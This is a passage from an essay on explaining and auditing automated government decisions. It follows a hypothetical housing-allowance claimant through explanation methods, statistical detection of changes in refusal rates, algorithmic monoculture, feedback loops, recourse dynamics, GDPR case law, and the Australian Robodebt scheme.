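Suppose that every line of the housing agency's letter to Ms Lind is accurate, although she cannot check this. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) compares a company explaining its own remote model to a nightclub bouncer, who can invent a reason that the rejected guest is likely to accept. But an honest agency is the more useful case, because if its letters still leave something out, the agency cannot fix that by being more honest.

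### Two programs, one letter

An explanation of one decision depends on the program in use that day and on one person's data. If *f* is the program and *x* is Ms Lind's data, her explanation is *E*(*f*, *x*). A different program *g* might give her the same result, *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*), and the same explanation, *E*(*g*, *x*) = *E*(*f*, *x*), while treating other people quite differently. Nobody could tell from her letter which of the two programs the agency runs.

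Her letter is detailed, so it is worth checking that this can really happen. The hardest part to reproduce is the list of contributions, because these are Shapley values and start from an average over other tenants. However, a proof by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, relies on a useful fact about the usual way of calculating them. They depend only on that average and on the program's predictions for data that share at least one exact value with hers. Now take the tenants who live alone, have only one job, and differ from Ms Lind in every pay figure and in their start date. The agency could use either of these programs on them:

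| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions below the €1,600 limit | €1,500 for 90 per cent of them | €1,475 for 80 per cent of them |
| Predictions above the limit | €1,700 for 10 per cent | €1,700 for 20 per cent |
| Average prediction | €1,520 | €1,520 |
| Refusals | 10 per cent | 20 per cent |

If the programs give the same result for all data that share a value with Ms Lind's, they produce the same letter for her, including the counterfactual about her October pay. But Program B refuses twice as many of the other tenants, and the extra refusals could all be of people with irregular earnings.

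A perfect match requires a program intricate enough to treat very similar people differently, and Günther and colleagues show that whether an explanation is informative depends on this condition. They take all the programs that could have produced a person's result and keep only those that would also have produced her explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if the remaining set is less complex than the original, measuring complexity by how well the programs in a set can fit random labels on other data. For a large family of programs, such as decision trees of any depth, neither Shapley values nor ordinary counterfactuals are informative. Ms Lind's counterfactual rules out every program that would still have refused her on October pay of €1,660, but the remaining programs could treat everyone else in just as many different ways.

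The result is reversed for simple programs. If the agency's forecast were a weighted sum of its inputs, anyone who knew the weights and Ms Lind's own prediction could work out how it forecasts everybody's income. How much people can learn about the system from an explanation therefore depends on whether they know what kind of program produced it. An agency could help by disclosing that its program is simple, or by guaranteeing that an explanation changes only slowly as the data change.

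Günther and colleagues conclude that current methods for explaining single decisions are unsuitable for auditing and regulation, and they doubt that these methods satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act. The conclusion about auditing follows from their proofs, but their doubt about Article 86 is more debatable, because a claimant who wants to point out a one-off payment doesn't need to reconstruct the program. Her letter gives her the information she needs.

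### Rates and groups

Ms Lind's letter describes only one claimant's data, and even the program's full code would not give anyone the refusal rate. That rate is the share of claimants the program refuses, so it depends on who applies as well as on the code. If wages rise and the €1,600 limit stays the same, refusals will go up without any change to the software.

A single explanation can, however, prove that a problem occurs at least once. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a job applicant called Kenji whom a model would have accepted if he had been white, with everything else the same. They argue that he may demand a review for this reason, even if a smaller change, such as one more year of experience, would also have got him the job. Kenji has also learned that race affects the model's output in at least one case. But Huang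 and Grote do not infer that the model discriminates against his whole group. It might have treated nearly everyone else in the group correctly, and a model can harm a group without harming each of its members. Finding out how common the problem is requires counting cases.

Finding the relevant counterfactual can take some effort. A non-white woman who was rejected might also have been rejected as a white woman or a non-white man, but accepted as a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore means testing combinations of changes. If each of *k* protected characteristics has one alternative value, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to test, or seven for three characteristics and 63 for six.

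Group rates have their own weaknesses. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises audits that compare rates with a fixed threshold, because in small groups an apparent violation is often just noise. Ferrara also describes a "no-power zone", in which a group is too small for the data to show unfairness even if it exists. Equal rates can also conceal unequal treatment if a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, and the two effects cancel out.

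To detect this, Ferrara trains a second model to guess people's group from the Shapley values of their decisions. If it does better than chance, the original model is treating the groups differently. Explanations thus contain information that a table of outcomes lacks, but the method needs a great many of them. Ms Lind can't run this test because she has only her own letter, though the agency could run it now.

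### A rise from 10 to 12 per cent

Suppose the agency installs a new version of its software and the refusal rate rises from 10 to 12 per cent. At 40,000 claims a year, this means 800 more refusals. An outsider who sees only some of the decisions has to distinguish the rise from chance variation. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of decisions needed from each period:

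*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the refusal rates before and after the change. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of this size. The calculation is then:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0900 + 0.1056) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

The agency makes this many decisions in about five weeks. A lawyer who learned the outcomes of 100 randomly chosen claims from each period would have about a 7 per cent chance of detecting the rise, barely above the false-alarm rate. A real lawyer is in a worse position, because people come to her after a refusal. Nearly all the decisions in her files are refusals in both periods, so her only clue would be a few more clients, such as twelve in a year instead of ten, which would not seem odd to anyone.

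The required sample grows quickly as the change gets smaller:

| Change in the refusal rate | Decisions needed from each period |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20 per cent | about 200 |
| 10 to 15 per cent | about 680 |
| 10 to 12 per cent | about 3,800 |
| 10 to 11 per cent | about 14,700 |

Suppose a system drifts slowly, with five successive versions each adding one percentage point. To detect the change, someone who compares each version only with the one before needs roughly 15,000 or more decisions from both versions each time, which is over four months of the agency's work. Someone who kept the original figures could compare the fifth version with the starting point, and would need about 680 from each. Regular publication is therefore most useful if the early figures stay available and comparable.

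Aggregate figures can miss a change or leave its cause unclear. If only a twentieth of claimants belonged to the affected group, the agency would need nearly two years of claims from each period to detect a two-point rise among them. This is another example of Ferrara's no-power zone. The formula also assumes that the outcomes of different claims are independent, which would be false if, say, a wage settlement at a large employer pushed hundreds of tenants over the limit together. A detected rise could come from the new software or from a change in who applied. The agency, but not a claimant, could separate these effects by running the old version on the new claims.

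### The official's signature

No official looked at Ms Lind's claim, and her letter says so. Suppose her neighbour, Mr Brandt, receives a refusal signed by an official. His letter truthfully explains that the program recommended refusal and that the official considered the file and agreed.

Mr Brandt's explanation could come from an office where the official studies each file and rejects bad recommendations, or from one where she signs everything. He knows only that her decision matched the program's recommendation in his case. To find out whether she had any influence, he would need to know what she would have decided on the same file if the program had recommended granting the allowance. An agency can rerun a program on altered inputs, but it can't make an official forget a file and read it afresh. Evidence of her influence therefore has to come mostly from other cases, including how often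 she changes recommendations.

The file might contain clues, such as a note of a call to Mr Brandt's employer or a log showing that the official had the file open for eight seconds. Without such clues, the agency could truthfully answer an Article 86 request the same way in either office, by saying that the official took the program's recommendation into account. In the United Kingdom, Mr Brandt's right to the Article 22C safeguards could even depend on the difference between the two offices.

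Huang and Grote assume full automation because they think human involvement needs a separate paper. But they note that an official can misuse a good prediction or compensate for a bad one. An explanation of the program alone could therefore mislead Mr Brandt about how he lost the allowance, whether the prediction was good or bad.

### Errors somewhere nearby

An explanation that leaves out all of this might still serve its main purpose of helping one person challenge a bad decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine whether common explanation methods can do even that. They judge a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. For the housing allowance, let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that a tenant with data *x* will earn more than the limit, and let *τ* be the probability above which the agency is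 willing to refuse. Refusal is correct, given those data, if *p*(*x*) > *τ*. The agency doesn't know *p*, so it relies on a model's estimate and whatever data it has recorded.

People usually look for mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues analyse three such comparisons. One uses anchors, which are rules that determine the model's output for most data similar to the person's.

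| Method | Common-sense expectation | What a conflict proves, if the expectation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Very similar people should get the same decision | Some decision nearby is wrong |
| LIME | A change for the better should not lower someone's chances | Some probability estimate nearby is wrong |
| Anchor | Certain facts are reason enough for a decision | Some decision nearby is wrong |

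"Nearby" covers people with similar data, who may not include the claimant. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the agency would have granted the allowance to a tenant almost identical to Ms Lind. If the two deserve the same decision, the agency has made a mistake, but it might be in granting the other tenant the allowance. The common-sense judgment that similar people deserve the same decision can also be wrong. A lender may properly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, however alike they are otherwise. Since most models make errors somewhere, Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such conflicts are not enough to overturn a decision.

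They recommend other kinds of evidence. A claimant can show that the agency recorded her data wrongly and that the correct figures would reverse the result, or she can produce a relevant fact that the program did not use. If €300 of Ms Lind's October pay was a one-off bonus, a note from her employer would help her more than any explanation of the model. The letter she received invites her to send one, and its list of data shows her which figure to query.

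The most unusual evidence comes from training other models. Designers choose between many equally accurate models partly by convention or by chance. If the agency trained 100 such models in the same way and 30 would have granted Ms Lind's claim, at least 30 of the 100 are wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. Unless the agency has a good reason to prefer the model it chose, she has substantial grounds to contest the refusal.

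Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they require only enough evidence to justify a review, not a reversal. Kenji's counterfactual meets that standard. But a decision has many true counterfactuals, and an agency that chooses among them can leave out the damaging ones. Even an agency that chooses honestly may leave out one that would reveal an error. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. She would discover the mistake from a counterfactual only if it mentioned that ratio, but she would spot it at once if the bank showed her the record.

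Huang and Grote would let people put their own questions to the model with a caseworker's help, but only a limited number, because unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. With all these improvements, Ms Lind would have a much better chance of winning her case. But she would still be learning only about her own case, since even the verdicts of 100 models on her claim would not show how any of them treats other tenants.

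### Reasons for every step

A serious objection to this worry is that individual explanations are enough to protect human control, without statistics. On this view, an institution can lose control only through decisions that somebody makes. If each decision needs a reason that stands up to scrutiny, people will catch the bad ones as they happen, and a series of good decisions should not add up to a bad result.

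American credit law depends partly on the idea that a duty to explain decisions improves how they are made. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and its detailed rules, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, quotes the Senate's view in 1976 that creditors who must explain themselves will "effectively be discouraged from discriminatory practices". An officer at one lender argued that the duty makes developers ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world which variables they use. If so, the duty improves a system before it refuses anyone, without any applicant having to notice a pattern in its decisions. Whether it has reduced discrimination is disputed, and some analysts think the notices have little practical value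 for consumers.

This argument is good against unfair criteria but much weaker against a gradual loss of control, because the law requires reasons when an agency refuses a claim but not when managers make the decisions that shift control. Nobody applies for those decisions or receives a letter about them. They include letting software handle the easy claims, leaving a caseworker's post vacant and shortening the time allowed for reviews.

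A legislature could require reasons for those decisions too. That would help, but an argument by the economist Alfred Kahn suggests it would not be enough. In 1966 Kahn described the "tyranny of small decisions" with the example of a passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York. As Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts, the train ran in all weathers but was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway lost too much revenue and ended the service in May 1959, to the travellers' dismay.

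Each traveller had chosen sensibly, since no single car journey could close the line. But each car journey made it slightly less likely that there would be a train next winter, and nobody asked the travellers whether they wanted to keep it. Kahn argued, in a passage quoted by Futility Closet, that a hundred such choices in a market may produce a result that the same hundred people would have rejected in a vote. He proposed to test this by comparing what each person said they would have pledged every year to keep the train with what they spent on tickets.

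The ecologist William Odum (1982) extended the idea to public decisions in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*. One of his examples is the Florida Everglades, which suffered from many separate decisions to add wells, drainage canals and retirement villages, although nobody decided to restrict the flow of water into the wetland as a whole.

The same thing could happen at the housing agency. Suppose that each year software takes over a fifth of the claims that people still decide, because this shortens the queue without adding errors. After five years, people would decide 33 per cent of their original share, and after ten years, 11 per cent. The agency could give an accurate reason for each transfer. Its reasons might even get stronger, because deciding a claim by hand would become slower and more expensive as the number of caseworkers fell. Like the Ithaca train,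 experienced caseworkers are most valuable when the alternative breaks down, but a yearly comparison of queues and error rates would give that almost no weight.

The comparison with Kahn's travellers is limited because they had no way to decide together, whereas an agency has managers and a minister who could consider the overall change at any time. The public might also look at the totals and approve, since many people would prefer a quick decision to a human one. Kahn's argument establishes only that acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody chose. To avoid this, somebody has to ask the people entitled to decide whether the total is acceptable, and those people need figures that explanations of individual decisions don't contain, even taken together.

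### What a duty to give reasons can stop

A duty to give reasons can still prevent some decisions from being delegated to a model. Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to describe accurately the factors it actually considered. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the regulation, said that lenders could not excuse noncompliance by arguing that their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. It added that explanations drawn from approximate models might not be accurate enough. On this interpretation, a lender that can't explain a model's refusals isn't allowed to use the model to refuse people. O'Shaughnessy thinks the rules had already made lenders more cautious and may have steered them towards interpretable models. But the Bureau had been more accommodating under the previous administration, so how much the duty prevents depends on who enforces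 it.

A duty to give reasons protects people from opaque software, but it can't ensure that anyone can still do the work without software. A legible program easily meets the duty. The Dutch traffic fines that Bovens and Zouridis described followed written rules, yet officials had stopped handling ordinary cases. An agency could hand every claim to a transparent program, send every claimant a perfect explanation, and employ nobody who could decide a claim without the program.

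The form of the explanation also matters. Günther and colleagues prove that a rule without exceptions is informative even when the program may be a decision tree of any depth, because the rule fixes the outcome for a range of people. An ordinary counterfactual gives the outcome for only one other set of inputs. It could cover a range too if it came with a guarantee that no smaller change would have altered the outcome, but practical methods do not provide that guarantee. Rules lose this advantage once they allow exceptions, because a deep enough tree can produce almost any pattern of outcomes among the exceptions.

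Ms Lind's letter contains a rule of the stronger kind, the €1,600 limit. If a friend in the same position got the allowance with a predicted income of €1,620, the two of them would know that the rule had changed or that one of their letters was wrong. They could not learn this from a counterfactual about October pay. But the rule applies to *predicted* income, and the agency can change how it predicts. If a new version added €50 to everyone's forecast, more tenants would lose the allowance under the same rule, and a claimant would have to compare her letter with an old one to notice that the average forecast had risen.

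## What appears only when systems and people act on each other?

The housing agency example has so far covered one agency with one program and one stream of claims. Real agencies buy software from the same companies, use the same registers and train models on the results of their own earlier decisions. The people they decide about also change their behaviour in response. Some of the resulting harms are not caused by any single agency, so nobody could find them in one agency's figures, even if it published everything it knew about itself.

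### Refused by everyone

Suppose 100,000 people each apply to five agencies, and each agency refuses 20 per cent of them. If the decisions are independent, about 32 people (0.2⁵ of the total) will be refused by all five. If the agencies all run the same model on the same data, all five will refuse the same 20,000 people.

| | Five independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate at each agency | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
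| Refusals in total | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People whom no agency refuses | 32,768 | 80,000 |
| People whom all five refuse | 32 | 20,000 |

The agencies would publish identical refusal rates in both cases. Only someone who could link the agencies' decisions about each person would see the difference. A claimant with five refusals might suspect a common cause, especially if the letters all gave the same reason, but five agencies that each judged her separately and correctly could also have refused her.

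When organisations use the same algorithm, computer scientists call it *algorithmic monoculture*, after the practice of planting a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate for each user alone. Organisations that share an algorithm also share its mistakes, so one is less likely to pick up a good applicant whom another missed.

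*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed measuring this by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if failures were independent. In the example above, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.00032, or 625. In the paper's experiments, training separate models on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building them on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. The result about data matters for government because agencies with different software often use the same records. Ms Lind's pay figures came from the national payroll register, and a wrong entry there would mislead every agency that consults it.

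Commercial products also tend to fail the same cases. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues examined systems for recognising speech, facial emotion and sentiment that were on sale between 2020 and 2022. On one set of speech recordings, three companies' systems had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 per cent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7 per cent of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 per cent. When one system improved, on average only 10 per cent of its gains were on cases that both others got wrong, although such cases made up 27 per cent of those it could have fixed.

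Those systems are now old, but newer models have the same problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. They then simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the employers' choices had been independent, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. In the simulation, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a government that buys models from five suppliers cannot assume that the models' errors are independent.

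The best evidence from real decisions is about hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all of which screened applicants with models from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, and pymetrics reused their results for up to 330 days. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. The paper contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which fictitious applicants sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was close to what independent decisions would produce.

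We can conclude less from this contrast than it seems, because some real applicants are weaker than others and different models would reject them for the same good reasons. The earlier experiment used fictitious applicants who were about equally appealing, which removed most of that variation. The pymetrics data therefore show that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how many of those rejections were mistakes.

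In a further test, run at the researchers' request, pymetrics put 939 applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so people rejected everywhere they had applied might have succeeded elsewhere. If the models had been independent, applying to 10 positions similar to those they had chosen would have brought their risk of total rejection below 0.1 per cent. With the actual models they would have needed to apply to about 25, and a tenant doesn't have 25 housing agencies to try.

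In the same data, the company-wide figure hid disparities in individual positions. Across all positions, the models recommended Black applicants at 90 per cent of the rate for white applicants, well above the 80 per cent threshold below which US regulators look for discrimination. But about one in ten positions showed a statistically significant shortfall below that threshold, and those positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

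### When exclusion is a wrong

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that an arbitrary decision is not usually a special moral concern by itself. An applicant whom one employer rejects for a silly reason can still try another. The concern arises when many organisations use the same algorithm, or algorithms built on the same data, and a person loses access to a broad range of opportunities without a good enough justification. The refusals might then be intolerable together even if each is tolerable alone. In later work, discussed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), Creel adds that the people shut out could reasonably reject such a system if a cheap alternative would leave fewer people in their position. She suggests that organisations add some randomness to their decisions.

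Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture need not shut out more people. If 90 firms each hire one person from 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whichever algorithms the firms use. Firms that share a ranking don't all reject the same runner-up either, because once the first firm has hired its favourite, the next firm hires the runner-up. With three candidates, two firms and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left jobless whether or not the firms share a ranking. Monoculture shuts out more people only if every firm accepts anyone above a fixed score, and Hedden and Raghavan object that this implicitly assumes there are more jobs when firms use different algorithms.

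Other work on markets is also reassuring. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, found that a shared algorithm selects worse applicants but gives more applicants their first choice, because those who receive offers receive several. Kim and colleagues found the same benefit to applicants in simulations. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

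The reply is persuasive for jobs but much less so for benefits. A housing allowance has no fixed number of places. Everyone whose predicted income is below €1,600 gets it, which is the fixed-score case that Hedden and Raghavan set aside. If five agencies wrongly refuse the same tenant, nobody else receives the money, and no later agency has a vacancy to fill. But Hedden and Raghavan are right that a single shared algorithm is easier to inspect for discrimination than many interacting ones. A government that shares software across agencies could gain from this if it let somebody inspect the software and the agencies could still change it after an error was found.

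### Decisions that produce their own evidence

An agency usually trains its next model on what happened after its earlier decisions. If those decisions determined what the agency could observe, the new model has the same blind spots. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues modeled a police department that sends patrols wherever it has found crime before, and showed how this problem can keep getting worse.

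Suppose the department's records contain *a* crimes in district A and *b* in district B. Each day it sends its one patrol to A with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), and otherwise to B. The patrol finds a crime with probability *r* in A or *s* in B, and the department adds it to the records. The expected daily additions are:

A: *r* × *a*/(*a* + *b*)  B: *s* × *b*/(*a* + *b*)

If the districts have the same crime rate (*r* = *s*), each record grows in proportion to its present size. A department that starts with 60 recorded crimes in A and 40 in B will on average keep sending 60 per cent of its patrols to A, and nothing in the data corrects this towards an even split. If *r* is even slightly larger than *s*, A's share of the patrols approaches 100 per cent in the long run. This happens even with rates of 11 and 10 per cent, for which a proportionate split would be about 52 to 48.

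Crime reports from residents weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose giving a discovered crime less weight the more likely police were to be patrolling that district anyway. Their result is a mathematical one about a simplified police force, so it shows how the loop can arise but not how strong it is in any city. Yet each dispatch in the model has a true and sensible explanation, which is that the department had found more crime in that district.

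Later researchers study such loops more generally as *performative prediction*, in which a model's predictions change the data it is judged on. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) describes this research's distinction between stable and optimal models. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data its own use produces would yield the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own use would produce. The distinction matters for oversight because a stable model can look settled and accurate in every yearly report even though a different model would have served people better.

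An agency has less to worry about when it can see what happened after its decisions. The housing agency can look up the later earnings of tenants it refused, so it can discover that its forecasts were too high. It can't do the same with fraud checks, because it finds fraud only in the claims it investigates. It would need to investigate some claims at random and keep those results separate. An outsider would need to know whether it had done so.

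### Advice that too many people follow

The counterfactual about October pay in Ms Lind's letter will always be true of the program that decided her claim. But she and thousands of other tenants with similar letters will probably read them as advice. Computer scientists call such advice *recourse*.

*Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues, 2023) simulates what happens when many people follow advice on how to reverse a model's decision. In each of 50 rounds, 5 per cent of the people still rejected made the recommended changes, and the researchers then retrained the model. On one artificial dataset, the final models classified up to nearly a quarter of people differently from the originals, including some who had never received advice. Accuracy generally fell as well. The smallest change that reverses a decision moves a person only just past the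 model's threshold, and the simulation counted everyone who crossed it as a genuine success. A bank in this position would gradually lend to more people who couldn't repay. Advice that took people further past the threshold reduced the damage.

Later work did not assume that following the advice makes a person qualified, and the harm then fell on the people advised. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that invites programmers to interview if they have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Rejected applicants can easily raise their activity with tools that post automatically. Once many do, activity no longer indicates skill, the retrained model gives it no weight, and the company rejects them again. In a simulation based on college admissions data, acceptance among people who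 had followed standard counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80 per cent after retraining. The researchers had deliberately made superficial changes easier than real improvements, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Advice that improved people's actual qualifications remained effective after retraining in every setting they simulated.

This remedy doesn't suit a means-tested benefit. Tenants who postpone overtime from October to January will get a lower forecast without earning less over the year. If enough of them do it, October pay will stop predicting annual income and a retrained program will rely on it less. The only advice certain to keep working after retraining is to earn less all year, and no agency should tell tenants to do that.

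Advice can also fail when the model stays the same. Jabbari studied cases with a fixed number of places, where the cut-off rises as applicants improve. When every rejected applicant who could reach the old cut-off was advised to do so, they spent effort but their acceptance rate barely rose. Aiming higher worked better but took more effort. The results also gave a reason to advise fewer people. In one artificial population, extending advice from selected applicants to everyone who could reach their target raised the acceptance rate among those initially rejected from 13.9 to only 14.4 per cent and more than doubled the effort wasted on failed attempts.

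But somebody then has to choose whom to advise. On a standard set of US income data, Jabbari's method gave advice to 84 per cent of the eligible men and 67 per cent of the eligible women, because nothing in its objective required equal treatment. Advice on this scale is a policy with winners and losers, even though each person receives it as a private explanation. The agency knows how many similar letters it has sent and when it will next retrain its program. If it included both facts in the letter, Ms Lind could judge how long the advice was likely to last.

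### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell nearly 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, did not publish a full account until 30 September.

They traced the fall to a fund company that was selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Prices steadied after an automatic safeguard halted futures trading for five seconds. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader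 working from London, and said his fake orders had also contributed to the crash.

Anyone could have explained each program's orders by pointing to its rule, but investigators had difficulty because the orders were scattered across many exchanges and firms that kept separate records. In 2012 the SEC therefore required the exchanges to build a *consolidated audit trail*, a single database that tracks every order in US shares and options from its origin to its execution or cancellation. Firms began reporting to it in 2020, ten years after the crash.

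The trail has been controversial ever since, because of its cost and because it could show the government what every investor buys. In February 2025 the SEC exempted firms from reporting customers' names, addresses and years of birth. That July, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on who should pay. The trail kept collecting data after both decisions, but with less personal detail and with its funding unsettled.

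Benefit agencies don't trade with each other in milliseconds, so they are unlikely to fail in a crash of this kind. But finding the 20,000 people whom all five agencies refused would also require linked records, and a database of every citizen's dealings with the state would be at least as sensitive as one of their share trades. The database might not need names, since Bommasani and colleagues followed applicants across 156 employers using only an identification number for each person.

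### Adding up decisions in law

Courts have begun to consider harms that build up over many automated steps. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) argues that a series of small steps can together have the "significant" effect that triggers Article 22, even if no single step would. Otherwise, an organisation could avoid the article by splitting one large decision into many small ones.

Mike distinguishes missing one opportunity from an assessment that lowers a person's standing for future ones. In 2021 an Amsterdam court held that the ride-hailing company Uber's automated allocation of single rides did not affect drivers enough to count under Article 22, but that automatic fines imposed by its competitor Ola did. At the food delivery company Deliveroo, no single shift mattered much, but the ranking of riders affected all of them. Italy's data protection authority applied Article 22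 because the ranking determined who could book the busiest shifts.

Austria's employment service sorted jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chance of finding work and gave less support to the group with the lowest chances. The data protection authority found this unlawful, but a federal court overturned that finding. Mike still treats the case as an example of accumulation, because the label creates a lasting record that may later affect how connected systems treat the person.

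On this reasoning, and given the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, Ms Lind would have a good argument if her refusal entered a register and made the debt-collection office rate her as a worse risk. Her argument would be much weaker if five agencies had refused her independently. The cases Mike collects concern what one organisation did, or what one did with another's output, and none concerns the combined effect of decisions by unconnected bodies.

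Mike thinks that claimants' main obstacle is proving accumulated harm, rather than legal principle. Ms Lind could ask all five agencies for explanations and compare the answers, but she would learn only that they had all refused her. To argue that they shared an error, she would need to know what software and data each one used and how often they refused the same people. The GDPR also requires organisations to assess the impact of high-risk processing in advance, and Mike would have them include its cumulative effects. But each agency would normally assess its own system, so all five could do this conscientiously without anyone counting the people all five refuse.

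## When automated systems failed, did individual cases expose them?

People usually complain about a bad system before anyone publishes statistics on it, and a few determined complainants might be enough to stop it. In the five cases below, people did complain, and several won. Who else heard about a win, and which records the complainants could see, largely determined whether it led to a finding about the whole system.

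### Robodebt

The Australian scheme popularly known as "Robodebt" calculated supposed welfare debts by averaging the income in people's tax records. It began as a pilot in 2015 and went online nationally in September 2016. Averaging caused errors because entitlement depended on income in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. Averaging her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight of her claim.

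The notices showed people how much the government thought they had earned and over what period. People had to explain online why this differed from what they had reported. If they didn't reply, or their explanation seemed unsatisfactory, the welfare department assumed it had overpaid them, raised a debt and added a 10 per cent "recovery fee". A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the commission's criticism that people had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although nobody had given them reason to expect the question.

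Anyone who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Kyrou (2024), the judge who then led the tribunal, explains in the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that it heard first-tier welfare cases in private, with only the claimant present, and did not publish the results. Between 2016 and 2022, first-tier members questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, so the department lost about four in five of the decisions that took a position on the method.

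In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment and that the method was unlawful. He had put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. It sent written submissions instead of attending, and left two of the questions unanswered. Its lawyers found no grounds for an appeal, but the department kept averaging and did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases. The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

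An appeal would have moved the dispute to the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions. Claimants who had won had no reason to appeal, and the department had a strong reason not to. Kyrou quotes advice from May 2018 that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The department defended its position by pointing out that some tribunal members still accepted averaging. Those members may have accepted it partly because nobody had told them about the rulings against it.

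The government eventually repaid about 381,000 people, or about 700 people for each of these tribunal decisions. But one file was enough to find the fault, because averaging was a fixed rule that the software applied to everybody. A good legal argument against one debt therefore worked against nearly all of them. Individual cases revealed what was wrong with Robodebt hundreds of times, but the department could ignore them because so few people knew about them.

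The department also had aggregate evidence from the pilot, from which the Royal Commission concluded that about 60 per cent of the planned interventions would probably produce inaccurate debts. But senior officials measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and reported those results to the minister. A duty to publish those figures would have made the scheme look successful.

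Robodebt was facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in early 2017, officials withheld 2014 legal advice that averaging was inconsistent with the law. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a former deputy secretary had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). The government also used an exemption for Cabinet documents to refuse requests for an early draft of the policy, as AUSPUBLAW's *Commissioner Holmes' Revolution?* describes.

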